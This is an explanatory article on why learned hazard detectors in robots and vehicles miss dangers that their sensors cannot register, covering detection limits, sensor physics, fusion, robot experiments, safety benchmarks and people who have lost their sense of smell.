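# Single-sensor failures in learned systems that detect hazards

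## What does it mean to judge danger through one sensor?

A hazard detector takes in sensor readings and reports whether something that could cause harm is present. In robots and automated vehicles, the detector is usually a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following written rules. A single-sensor failure happens when the detector misses a hazard because its only sensor, or the one it relies on, provides no usable sign of it, even though the rest of the machine may be working perfectly.

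A kitchen robot whose only sensor is a colour camera has to pick up a pan and hand it to a person. Two identical stainless steel pans stand on the worktop, one just out of an oven at 180 °C and the other from a cupboard. The hot pan is a hazard, which is an object or condition that can cause harm if the robot does not respond to it. Handing it over as though it were cold would be a miss, meaning a hazard that is present but not reported. Refusing to hand over the cold pan would be a false alarm. Metal glows visibly only above roughly 500 °C, so the two pans look the same in a colour image. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm on nearly the same problem, using identical bottles of hot and cold water. Its success rate was 32% with a colour camera alone and 78% with a heat camera added.

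### From the pan to the robot's hand

The chain begins with a physical signal, meaning energy that reaches the sensor from the object. Both pans reflect the kitchen light in the same way, but the hot one also gives off far more infrared radiation. A sensor turns one kind of signal into numbers, called the reading. The pixels of a colour camera measure red, green and blue light during a short exposure but not the infrared that distinguishes the pans, so that difference is lost before any software runs.

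Engineers call each kind of sensor signal a channel, or modality. Examples include camera images, radar returns, heat images, sound, gas readings, and the 3D point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light.

The reading next passes through a network, whose layers turn raw pixels into learned features, which are numerical summaries of edges, textures and shapes that proved useful in training. A cue is any property of the signal that a person or machine uses to judge something. Detectors rely heavily on cues because sensors measure little directly. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates what a sensor measures from what software has to infer. A single camera measures light, so software has to infer distance from cues such as the size of an object in the image, foreshortening and the way texture gets finer further off. Software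 can misjudge distance even with these cues, and the image contains no cue at all for the temperature of a bare steel pan.

The last stage of the detector turns the features into a score, say 0.2 for "hot pan", and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold chosen by the engineers. A planner then picks an action. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) points out that the planner has to treat the perceived world as ground truth, since it has no other source to check it against. If the hot pan scores below the threshold, even a planner with no errors will hand it over. Some newer robots have no separate detector. In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, one network turns images and a written instruction directly into movements. *Thermo-VLA* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) observes that these models still work mostly from colour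 images. The chain from image to action is the same, except that there may be no intermediate "hot" or "cold" for an engineer to inspect.

### Four causes of a miss

The pan robot fails because the hazard gives no signal in its channel. Better lighting would not help, and neither would a cleaner lens.

A different problem arises when conditions degrade a signal that the sensor can normally detect. Fog and darkness degrade camera images, while rain or snow weakens a lidar's laser pulses and scatters some of the light back before it reaches an object. In the kitchen, steam might hide a knife that the same camera would record clearly a minute later.

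The sensor may also be broken. Molloy and McDermid write that total camera failure is now rare, but that manufacturers have less control over intermittent failures and processing errors.

The last and least obvious cause is that the system has learned to ignore its other working sensors. Suppose the kitchen robot does have a heat camera, but in every training example the hot pan sat on a red trivet. The network could then get every example right from the colour image alone, so nothing in training pushed it to use the heat image. If someone puts a hot pan on a bare worktop, the robot treats it as cold, even though the pan shows up brightly in the heat image. This is called modality dominance, which is when a trained network relies on one channel although others carry useful information.

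The car industry handles these causes under two safety standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera. The other three causes fall under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). They are functional insufficiencies, which are hazardous limits of a system that is working as designed. The standard's examples include a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly and a lack of robustness to varying sensor input or to the rules used for fusion. It also covers insufficiencies in algorithms based on artificial intelligence. Under the standard, fog is a triggering condition, a specific circumstance that sets off the hazardous behaviour.

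The border between the standards is not sharp, since ISO concedes that one could read a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault, that is, a design error. The difference is that engineers applying ISO 26262 assume the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. An inspector could test every part of the pan robot against its specification and find no departure, because the specification itself relies on a colour camera for a job that involves temperature. Weather appears under both standards. A sensible reading is that ISO 26262 covers rain that shorts out a camera and ISO 21448 covers rain that blurs its image. Both standards were written for road vehicles, but the distinction also applies to kitchens. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends both to the risks of machine learning in cars.

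The distinction matters in practice because adding a second, identical colour camera is a good remedy for a broken camera but doesn't help the system detect that the pan is hot.

### The limit on any detector

Simple probability shows how bad the pan robot's position is. Let P₁ be the distribution of readings when the hazard is present and P₀ the distribution when it is absent. "Reading" here means everything the detector receives. For a particular reading x, the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) gives how many times more often x turns up with the hazard than without it. Bayes' rule then updates the odds of a hazard:

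odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

For the two pans, P₁ and P₀ are the same distribution, so the ratio is 1 for every image and no image changes the odds. If a fifth of the pans in this kitchen are hot, the probability that a pan is hot is still 20% after studying its image.

Let φ(x) be the probability that a detector raises an alarm on reading x. Its hit rate is the average of φ over P₁, and its false-alarm rate is the average of φ over P₀. When the two distributions coincide, these averages are equal, so every detector's hit rate equals its false-alarm rate. A robot that catches 90% of hot pans also flags 90% of cold ones, and one that never raises a false alarm never catches a hot pan. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

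Most hazards leave at least a faint trace, and for them there is a more general bound. The total variation distance between P₀ and P₁, written TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of readings. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For every detector,

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁)

To prove the bound, let A be the set of readings that trigger an alarm. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is P₁(A) − P₀(A), which by definition cannot exceed TV. Substituting 1 minus the miss rate for the hit rate gives the bound. A detector that sometimes alarms at random is a mixture of fixed rules, so the bound applies to it too. *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* (Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito, 2026) states that the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is exactly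 1 − TV. A detector attains this minimum by raising an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1.

Some invented numbers show what a weak cue is worth. Say a haze of burnt oil hangs over 30% of hot pans, and steam from a neighbouring pot puts a similar haze over 5% of cold ones. Nothing else in the images differs. Then TV is 0.25 and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.75. A robot that alarms on haze hits that minimum, missing 70% of hot pans and flagging 5% of cold ones. But suppose the kitchen insists on catching 90% of the hot pans. The best the robot can do is alarm on every haze and, at random, on most of the clear images too, and it ends up flagging about 86% of the cold pans. The cue has bought a drop from 90% to 86%. (The error rates now sum to 0.96. The bound gives the best possible sum, and a detector tuned for very few misses will often sit well above it.)

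A larger network cannot get below the limit, because it only widens the choice of φ, and the argument already covers every φ. More training data gives better estimates of P₀ and P₁, but that doesn't help when the two distributions are identical. Taking more pictures of the same bare pan doesn't help either. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, adds up over independent readings, so n readings carry n times the divergence of one. For the bare pan, the divergence of one reading is zero, so the total stays zero. Repeated pictures would help with the haze if they were independent, but consecutive video frames hardly are.

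*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) extends this kind of reasoning from detection to action. It derives an upper bound on the expected reward a robot can earn in a task, whatever its network size, training method or computing power. The paper computes this bound for three problems, including obstacle avoidance with a noisy depth sensor, and compares it with the performance of actual controllers. The bound depends on how much information the sensor gives about the state of the world and on how well the robot could do without the sensor. In the pan example, a robot with no temperature information could still avoid burning anyone by leaving every pan on a cooling rack for an hour before handing it over, though this would be slow. The sensor limits how well the robot can tell the pans apart, but how much harm follows depends on how much the robot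 loses by being cautious.

The bound should be used with caution because nobody knows the true TV for real camera images of real hazards. When a network fails to separate two cases, there may be no cue, or training may not have found it. We know from physics that there is no cue for bare steel, but there may be one for a pedestrian in thin fog, so more data or a better network may well be worth trying in that case.

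A different reading does help the pan robot. If the camera's view includes the hob, a lit burner under one pan or steam rising from it makes P₁ and P₀ differ. Memory helps in the same way, because a robot that recorded the pan coming out of the oven ten minutes ago can include that frame in its reading. These cues change P₀ and P₁, but the limit still applies, since the ceiling that Majumdar and colleagues derived already allows for robots that use their whole history of observations. Their weakness is that they are indirect. An induction hob has no flame, and someone may move the pan while the robot is charging. A robot that judges heat by burners can do well on average and still miss those pans.

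### Combining channels

The more direct remedy is to add another kind of sensor. Molloy and McDermid consider it difficult, if not impossible, to interpret a complex road scene accurately with a single sensor, and say that manufacturers typically fit complementary sensors for this reason. Sensor fusion combines several channels into one judgement, and its forms differ mainly in the stage at which they combine the channels.

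Early fusion combines the sensors' raw data. The kitchen robot could lay its heat image over its colour image, so that each pixel holds four numbers instead of three, and feed the result to one network. That network can then learn fine-grained relations, such as warmth that follows the rim of a pan exactly. But the images have to line up pixel by pixel, and a lidar's point cloud has no pixels until software projects it onto the image. A failed channel also corrupts the input to the system's only network.

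Middle fusion gives each channel its own first layers and then merges the learned features. Thermo-VLA, for example, splits the heat image into one view of what is colder than the background and another of what is hotter, and extracts features from each. It adds these to the features from the robot's head-mounted colour camera, weighting the colder and hotter features by two numbers that sum to one and depend on the text input, including the written instruction. An instruction to fetch the hot object can therefore raise the weight on the hotter features. The original colour features stay in the sum, and the heat features act as a correction to them. On four tasks that depended on temperature, this design succeeded 18 percentage points more often than a model that received the heat image as just another picture, so how a model merges its channels can matter as well as how many it has. However,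 the merging step is learned, so training can also teach the network to give a useful channel almost no weight.

Late fusion runs a complete detector on each channel and combines only their outputs. The detectors are easy to test separately, and one can fail without corrupting the other's input. The result depends heavily on the combining rule. In the kitchen where a fifth of the pans are hot, suppose the heat detector gives a pan a 97% chance of being hot, while the colour detector stays at 20% because its image provides no information about heat. Averaging the two gives 58.5%, so a robot with an alarm threshold of 60% hands over the hot pan. Multiplying likelihood ratios, which is correct when the channels' errors are independent, keeps the estimate at 97% because the colour image contributes a ratio of 1.

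Whichever form the engineers choose, the sensors' measurements of where things are have to match. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes what happens if a car's forward camera and its lidar drift one degree out of alignment. At 100 metres their measurements differ by 1.75 metres sideways, and the software can pair a pedestrian in the image with laser points from something else, even though both sensors have detected the pedestrian. The tracking software then reports the pedestrian's position with too small a margin of error, and the planner accepts an unsafe gap.

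## Which hazards leave no trace in which sensor?

A second sensor helps only if it responds to something the first one does not, so the choice depends on what each kind measures. Cameras, heat cameras and microphones are passive sensors, which collect energy that the scene already gives off or reflects. Lidar, radar and ultrasound are active sensors, which send out a pulse or wave and measure what comes back. A gas sensor works only when the gas reaches it.

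### Cameras

A colour camera registers only visible light, so its images show no trace of a colourless gas, the voltage on a bare wire, or the temperature of a steel pan.

A camera can miss clear glass even though the glass is solid and in full view. A clean pane lets through roughly nine-tenths of the visible light and reflects most of the rest like a mirror. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *GlassGuard* that the pixels covering a pane mostly show the scene behind it or a reflection in it. Software that infers distance from texture and size therefore tends to return the distance to the wall behind a glass door. If a box stands in front of a mirror, the image contains a second box that looks as far behind the glass as the real one is in front of it.

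Darkness, fog and glare all reduce contrast in camera images. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* also describes how cameras can miss the light from LED traffic signals and brake lights, which flicker too fast for people to notice. Suppose a lamp flashes 100 times a second and stays lit for 2 milliseconds each time. A camera exposure of 1 millisecond, which is normal in bright sun, misses the lit phase in 70% of frames, so the lamp looks switched off in those frames. Some car cameras now have exposure modes to prevent this.

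### Lidar

A lidar times a laser pulse and computes distance as the speed of light × the round-trip time ÷ 2. A return after 20 nanoseconds comes from 3 metres away. The method works well on rough surfaces, which scatter the light in all directions, including back to the sensor. Smooth surfaces reflect it in one direction, so it may miss the sensor. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) lists windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies as examples.

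When a lidar pulse meets a glass door, most of it passes through and returns from the wall behind. The glass reflects some of it, but this reflection misses the sensor unless the lidar faces the pane almost squarely. When it misses, the robot's map shows free space where the door is. According to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), lidar detects glass reliably only from close by and nearly head-on.

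Some lidars can recover part of the loss by recording two returns per pulse. For a glass pane 3 metres away and a wall behind it at 8 metres, the returns arrive after 20 and 53 nanoseconds. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* (2024) uses a difference between the strongest and the last return as a sign of a reflective surface, though fog, smoke and the edges of ordinary objects also produce this difference.

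GlassGuard relies on the frame instead. A vision model marks glass in the camera image, the lidar locates the frame around it, and the software places a flat obstacle between the frame's parts. The software then checks the obstacle's angle against the outline in the image, because a badly placed pane would block a real corridor. Over 2.1 km of robot travel through nine sites, the method covered 82% of the glass, compared with at most 61% for earlier methods using the same camera. It also marked 5 to 17 times less free space as blocked. A panoramic camera raised coverage to 85%. The method would presumably work much less well on frameless glass.

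Mirrors cause false points, called ghosts, as well as gaps in lidar data. The pulse bounces off the mirror, hits a real object and returns the same way, so the lidar reports a point behind the mirror. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) also found ghosts from water and metal. Older software removes a ghost by comparing it with the real object it copies. This works for a fixed scanner with an all-round view, but a lidar on a moving robot rarely captures the ghost and the object in the same scan.

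Dark surfaces absorb most of a lidar pulse, and if the rest is weaker than the background noise, the lidar records nothing, as *SurfFill* (2025) notes. For a surface wider than the beam, the returned energy falls with the square of the distance, so a black surface that reflects 5% of the light gives the same return at 50 metres as a white one that reflects 80% gives at 200 metres.

On a wet road, water fills the rough texture of the asphalt, and a lidar pulse that arrives at a shallow angle reflects forward instead of scattering back. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) includes the resulting gaps in the ground data among the sensor faults it catalogues. Software has difficulty interpreting these gaps because a missing return could mean that the road is wet, the object is black, or nothing is there.

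Fog weakens a lidar pulse exponentially with distance, both on the way to the target and on the way back. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of a light beam is left. If a pulse travels that far and back, 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of its light is left, even before subtracting what the target absorbs.

### Radar

Car radars send out radio waves at 76 to 81 GHz. They measure the distance to whatever reflects the waves and, from the Doppler shift, how fast that distance is changing. The waves, about 4 millimetres long, pass through fog easily, and the radar works equally well at night. Radars measure direction less well, because they have to infer it from small differences between the signals at their antennas. The antenna array behind a bumper is small, so it has trouble separating objects at similar angles, and many older car radars hardly measure height.

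Automotive radar has a well-known blind spot for stopped vehicles, caused by the software rather than the physics. When a car drives at 30 metres per second, everything stationary ahead approaches it at that speed, or slightly less if it is off to one side. That includes signs, manhole covers and overhead bridges, as well as a lorry stopped in the lane. A radar without height information can't distinguish the lorry from a bridge, and a car that braked hard for every bridge would endanger the traffic behind it. Engineers have therefore often programmed driver-assistance systems to ignore or discount returns whose closing speed matches the car's own speed, even though the lorry reflects a strong signal. This reduces false alarms but causes more misses, as raising a detector's threshold would.

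The same rule can filter out a pedestrian who is walking straight across the radar's line of sight. The Doppler shift measures only motion towards or away from the radar, so the pedestrian, apart from their swinging arms and legs, has the same closing speed as a lamp post.

Newer "4D" radars also measure height. According to the sensor survey, Continental's ARS548 resolves about 2° vertically. That is 3.5 metres at a distance of 100 metres, which is enough to separate a motorway bridge from something on the road, but at 200 metres it is 7 metres, which is too coarse to tell them apart.

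Other gaps in radar come from physics. People, plastic and dry wood reflect far less than metal, and a large metal object can hide the weak echo of something beside it. Radio waves that bounce off a crash barrier produce ghost objects, as mirrors do for lidar. Heavy rain adds clutter at short range, and water or dirt on the radar's cover weakens the signal.

### Ultrasound

The small round sensors in a car's bumper emit ultrasound and time the echo. Air absorbs ultrasound quickly, which limits the sensors' range to a few metres. A car at 30 metres per second covers 5 metres in a sixth of a second, so these sensors are useful for parking and for slow robots but not for fast driving.

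Ultrasonic sensors can detect glass, which reflects sound about as well as a brick wall does, so robot builders have added them to depth cameras. But a slanted pane deflects the sound away, and foam or thick clothing absorbs it. Thin posts return little sound, and low objects may lie below the beam. Mud, ice, wind and the hiss of a lorry's air brakes all interfere. An echo carries no information about temperature or chemistry, so the sensor cannot detect that a pan is hot.

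### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera measures the long-wave infrared that surfaces give off because of their temperature. Per square metre, the total radiation leaving an opaque surface is

εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT₀⁴

where T is the temperature of the surface and T₀ that of its surroundings, both in kelvin, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of an ideal surface's radiation that the real one emits. The second term is radiation from the room that the surface reflects.

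Polished steel has an emissivity of roughly 0.1. Including the radiation it reflects, a polished steel pan at 180 °C in a room at 20 °C gives off about as much as a matt black one at 50 °C. It would still look warmer than a cold pan, but the kitchen robot would hand it over if its alarm were set at 60 °C. A soot-covered pan would read close to its true temperature.

The more basic limit is thermal crossover, when an object and its background emit the same amount of infrared, so the contrast between them disappears. Outdoors this can happen twice a day, as the ground and the objects on it warm and cool at different rates. A warm road can also emit the same amount of infrared as a pedestrian's clothing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the missing signal can't be recovered from a passive thermal image.

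Ordinary glass blocks most long-wave infrared, so a mirror appears in a heat image as a flat surface near room temperature. The detector therefore doesn't draw a false second box around a reflection. But a person or fire behind a window doesn't appear in the image either.

Thermal cameras also measure surfaces, not the air between them. Wagner, Rao and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* that a robot near a fire would have to walk through that air. Their four-legged robot locates the fire by clustering points hotter than 100 °C, then plans a path around the hottest area. Because the camera doesn't measure the heat along that path, the robot estimates it with a model that assumes a flame temperature of 1,200 °C and radiation that falls with the square of the distance.

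A system can miss a hazard even when its heat sensor gives a clear reading, because the alarm also depends on the rule that interprets the reading. *Chemist Eye* (2025), a monitoring system for automated laboratories, flags a possible fire when its infrared station measures more than 400 °C at a place the user has chosen, such as a hotplate. A pan at 180 °C would not trigger this rule, and a fire in a waste bin might not either if the bin is outside the chosen places.

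### Microphones and gas sensors

A microphone measures pressure waves in the air. It can pick up a siren behind a building, where no camera or lidar has a line of sight, but it registers nothing from a silent hazard. Background noise masks faint sounds, and echoes make it harder to locate the source of a sound.

Some invisible hazards, such as gas escaping under pressure and electrical discharges, emit high-frequency sound. *Vision-Ultrasound Robotic System based on Deep Learning* (2025) describes a robot with a 112-channel acoustic camera, which works out the direction of a sound from its slightly different arrival times at many microphones. Using this and a video camera, the robot detected gas leaks with 99% accuracy, and in tests with added noise and echoes it beat conventional models by up to 44 percentage points. The acoustic camera would miss solvent evaporating from an open bottle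 or a live wire that isn't discharging, because neither would produce a sound for it to detect.

A gas sensor responds only to the substances it was built for, and measures their concentration only at its own location. The gas has to drift to the sensor, which takes time and depends on draughts. The sensor doesn't show which direction the gas came from, and it registers nothing from a sealed container.

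### Hazards against sensors

In this table, "weak" means that a sensor detects the hazard only at close range, at a good angle, or through an indirect cue. The ratings come from the physics above, not from a common test.

| Hazard | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Ultrasound | Thermal camera | Microphone | Gas sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot steel pan | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
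| Clear glass door | weak | weak | weak | yes | weak | no | no |
| Stopped lorry 100 m ahead | yes | yes | yes, but software may discard it | no | yes | no | no |
| Pedestrian at night, 50 m ahead | weak | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Pedestrian in dense fog, 50 m ahead | weak | weak | yes | no | weak | no | no |
| Ambulance behind a building | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Clear solvent on the floor | weak | no | no | no | weak | no | yes |
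| Gas leak under pressure | no | no | no | no | weak | yes | yes |
| Voltage on a wire with no current | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

No sensor in the table detects every hazard, and none detects the one in the last row. A camera can show a bare wire, but it takes another instrument, such as a voltage tester, to tell whether the wire is live.

### A robot arm with and without a heat camera

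The table predicts that a robot with only a colour camera will do no better than chance on some tasks. Safe-Night VLA, which Yu and colleagues published in March 2026, allows a direct check. They trained four versions of one pretrained vision-language-action model. One received colour images only, one colour and depth, one colour and heat, and one all three. Blank images replaced the missing channels in both training and testing, so no version lost a channel it had learned to use. The training data were 600 demonstrations by a human operator.

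In the first task, the arm had to pick up either the hot water bottle, at about 60 °C, or the cold one, at about 20 °C, as instructed. A third object, which was warm and absent from training, stood nearby so that the arm couldn't succeed simply by heading for any heat. In the second task, the arm had to dig up a warm chicken wing from under half a centimetre of cat litter, where its heat made a faint warm patch on the surface. In the third, the arm had to touch a box next to a mirror, after training that included one or two real boxes but never a mirror. This test scored only the first movement the model proposed. Each bottle and digging result came from 50 trials, and each box result came from 20.

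| Task | Light | Colour | Colour + depth | Colour + heat | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles | normal | 32% | 24% | 78% | 72% |
| Bottles | dim | 0% | 10% | 10% | 56% |
| Buried object | normal | 14% | 24% | 60% | 74% |
| Buried object | dim | 0% | 0% | 42% | 68% |
| One box | normal | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| One box | dim | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
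| Box and mirror | normal | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Box and mirror | dim | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

In normal light, the colour-only version's result on the bottle test is close to what guessing would give. An arm that knows the right bottle succeeded 78% of the time, so an arm that picks at random should succeed about half as often, or 39% of the time. The colour-only version succeeded 32% of the time. The team also ran every test with a safety filter, a control layer that adjusts each movement to keep the arm away from known obstacles. With the filter, the arm that knows the right bottle succeeded 86% of the time and the colour-only version 42%, close to the 43% expected from guessing.

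A robot can fail even when one sensor registers the hazard, if it needs another sensor to act on it. In dim light, the colour-plus-heat version's success rate on the bottles fell from 78% to 10%, no better than colour plus depth. The team simulated the darkness by dimming only the colour images, so the heat image still showed which bottle was hot. But the arm also has to know where the bottle is and how to grasp it, and this version seems to have got that from colour. Adding depth brought the success rate back up to 56%. The cold bottle was a further difficulty because it was near room temperature and barely stood out in the heat image.

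The mirror results are weaker evidence for the value of the heat camera than the results with the bottles and the buried object. Without the filter, adding the mirror cut the colour-only version's successes from 13 to 2, while the colour-plus-heat version went from 10 to 12, which fits the physics. But the filter alone raised the colour-only version from 2 to 12, although the filter has no information about mirrors. With the filter on and the colour images dimmed, that version still scored 13 of 20, even though the images gave it very little information. Many of the failures must therefore have been badly executed movements, not reaches for the reflection. According to the paper, movements blocked by the filter counted as failures, which makes so large an improvement hard to explain.

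Yu and colleagues say they designed these tasks to expose the blind spots of colour-only robots. The results show that a model can use a heat image when the task depends on it, but not how often a household robot would meet such a task.

### A laboratory robot with a gas sensor

In *PREVENT*, Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran staged tests of a mobile laboratory robot that carries chemical samples. They fitted it with two cameras and two gas sensors, which respond to volatile organic compounds, the vapours that solvents give off. The robot's lidar could not detect a small vial, a contaminated glove or a spill on the floor.

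The team first tested each sensor alone on three tasks: driving to a station, picking up a rack of vials and putting a rack down. An image classifier trained to separate hazardous scenes from safe ones was right in 96.7%, 96% and 92% of runs, respectively. Most of its errors involved small transparent objects or an uncapped vial in the slot furthest from the camera. The gas sensor was right in 88%, 90% and 90% of runs. Its alarm threshold of 2.5 parts per million was based on readings from sealed vials, but the isopropanol concentration often stayed below that even when a vial was open or had spilt. The sensor also missed some partly closed vials and reacted too late to three hazards that appeared suddenly while the robot was driving.

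The camera and the gas sensor make partly different errors, so combining them is worthwhile. A sheet of paper over a spill hides it from the camera, but the gas sensor may still detect it. A dry object in the gripper's way gives off no vapour but is easy to photograph. The uncapped vial in the far slot is hard for both to detect because it is small in the image and its vapour has further to travel.

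The combined system made no errors in its final test of 60 runs, 30 of which contained a hazard. That is encouraging, but zero misses in 30 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. The hazards were also staged versions of the kinds in the training images. Checking added 8% to the time for the driving task and 57% to the time for the slowest handling task when nothing was wrong.

Either channel can stop the robot while it drives, but a second vision model then classifies the scene and determines whether to continue or call a person. The response to a gas alarm therefore depends on camera images even when the camera can't detect the spill, so the vision model could in principle override a correct alarm. In the team's trials, the combined system did handle a paper-covered spill correctly.

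### What household-safety benchmarks can measure

Many developers test robot models on benchmarks made only of images. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) places a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, in a simulated home, where it moves around and reports five kinds of hazard: fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping and dangers to children. Each hazard is an object in the wrong place, such as a pillow on a stove, a microwave in a sink or a knife on a coffee table.

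These hazards were chosen to be visible. The team generated 3,042 candidates and had a model examine each from ten viewpoints. The 580 that remained were those where the objects and their positions were clear and the arrangement really was hazardous. This makes sense for a test of visual inspection, because a hazard that nobody could identify from the images would only add noise to the scores. But it also excludes hazards that don't show in images, such as a stove that is hot but looks cold.

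The best commercial model tested, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 34.7 on F1, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of hazards found. A human inspector scored 98.0 on a sample of the tasks. The inspector worked from the same kind of images, so the models' low scores come from poor exploration and recognition, not from the sensor. Training on suitable examples raised a small model's score from 18.7 to 45.3, and newer models may well do better.

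The similarly named *HomeSafe-Bench*, by Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), uses 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous, some from a physics simulator and others from a video generator. One of its categories covers heat, chemicals and electricity, and its guidelines give "hot surfaces" as an example of a hazard that requires knowledge of physical properties. But the models receive only video frames. They can identify a hot surface from flames, steam or context, but a plain steel pan in a generated video has no actual temperature.

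The 438 videos also include no safe ones, so a model that always raised an alarm would get a perfect detection rate. InternVL3.5-8B detected 97% of the hazards, but in 54% of all the videos it gave its warning before the dangerous action had begun. Pu and colleagues account for this with a second score that rewards good timing. The same model scored 28 out of 100 on it, the best result in their comparison.

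A model could score 100 on both benchmarks and still hand over every hot pan that looks cold. A benchmark that tests for this failure would need pairs of scenes with identical images but different temperatures. In both scenes, the model should report that it can't tell from the image whether the pan is hot, then use another sensor or treat the pan as hot.

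## How do people miss dangers when one sense fails or misleads them?

A person who cannot smell will often miss a gas leak, much as the kitchen robot misses a hot pan, because their other senses don't detect it. A gas alarm solves much of this problem. Other people have all their senses but misjudge a danger because a usually reliable cue misleads them. This is harder to fix, since the person gets a clear impression and has no particular reason to doubt it.

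### Life without a sense of smell

Lee, Luke and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of olfactory disorders on personal safety and well-being*, surveyed 432 people with smell disorders through the British charity Fifth Sense. Respondents reported how many hazardous events their smell loss had caused in the previous five years. An event was an incident if it involved harm or a risk of serious harm, and a scare if the person failed to smell something but came to no harm, for example after leaving a hob on. About 32% reported at least one food incident, such as eating something spoiled, 15% a gas incident and 35% a gas scare. One respondent ended up in hospital on oxygen after gas escaped from pipes under the bed.

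These rates are rough estimates. The percentages use all 432 respondents as the base, but 159 of them have no food answer on record, and among the 273 who do, 51% reported an incident. Nobody tested the respondents' sense of smell. People who follow a smell-loss charity have probably had more trouble than most, and memory is unreliable over five years. One respondent quoted in the paper dates their gas incident to before that period. About 60% of respondents had taken precautions at home, and some had avoided living anywhere with gas, which lowers the rates.

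The survey also had no comparison group, and people with a normal sense of smell sometimes eat spoiled food. Two studies of clinic records do include a comparison group. *Hazardous events associated with impaired olfactory function* (2004) covers 445 patients who took smell tests between 1983 and 2001. *Risk factors for hazardous events in olfactory-impaired patients* (Pence and colleagues, 2014) covers 704 patients seen between 1983 and 2013. The table gives the share who reported at least one hazardous event.

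| Tested sense of smell | Records to 2001 | Records to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| Mildly impaired | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Moderately impaired | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Severely impaired | 34.1% | 32.4% |
| None | 45.2% | 39.2% |

The steady rise down each column is fairly good evidence that smell loss itself causes some of the events. But the first row suggests that nearly half of the events in the last row would have happened anyway. The most common type in the 2004 study was a burnt pot or pan, which takes inattention as well as a missing sense. The two columns do not independently confirm each other, since both studies used a university clinic's records starting in 1983 and may share many patients. The people in the first row had also come to a smell and taste clinic, so they were hardly typical.

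*The impact of olfactory loss on quality of life* (Oleszkiewicz, Croy and Hummel, 2025) estimates that dangerous events involving potential poisoning are two to three times as frequent in people with anosmia, the loss of all useful smell. The clinic ratios of 2.4 and 2.2 fit that range. Fear of dangers is far more common than serious incidents, however. *Hidden consequences of olfactory dysfunction* (Keller and Malaspina, 2013) collected accounts from 1,000 patients, 725 of whom also filled in a questionnaire. On the questionnaire, 72% said they were scared of exposure to dangers, while the paper cites five accounts in which the patient had failed to notice a gas leak. *Human olfactory dysfunction* (Schäfer, Schriever and Croy, 2021) notes that questionnaires in this field often measure fears, presumably because undetected fires and leaks are rare.

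Many people with a poor sense of smell don't know it, so they have no reason to buy a gas detector. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which 9.5% of people reported a smell disorder when asked, but testing found one in 28.8%. Schäfer and colleagues describe another study in which 3.4% of 9,139 people who said their smell was normal had practically none. Even people born without smell, or their parents, first notice it at around the age of ten on average, and another 13 years pass before a diagnosis.

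People who know their sense of smell has failed often rely on someone else's. Several of Lee's respondents had left the gas on until a partner or parent came in and smelled it. This works only if the other person can smell properly. One respondent, who had parosmia (a distorted sense of smell) after Covid-19, noticed what seemed to be damp in the kitchen. A carer who also had long Covid agreed that it was damp, which made the mistake more convincing. Four days later, a second carer came back from holiday and recognised the smell as gas. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, in which one condition disables two sensors at once.

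### Giving gas a smell

Natural gas has no colour or smell. In 1937 a gas explosion destroyed a school in New London, Texas, and the state legislature responded by authorising rules on odorants, according to the Nebraska State Fire Marshal's *Natural Gas Odorization*. Gas companies now add sulphur compounds called mercaptans, which smell of rotten eggs, so people can smell a leak.

The US regulation *Odorization of gas* (eCFR) requires gas to smell strongly enough that a person with a normal sense of smell can readily detect it at one-fifth of the lower explosive limit. Natural gas explodes in air only at concentrations between 5% and 15%, so people should notice it at 1%. That is a comfortable margin for someone who is awake, at home and able to smell.

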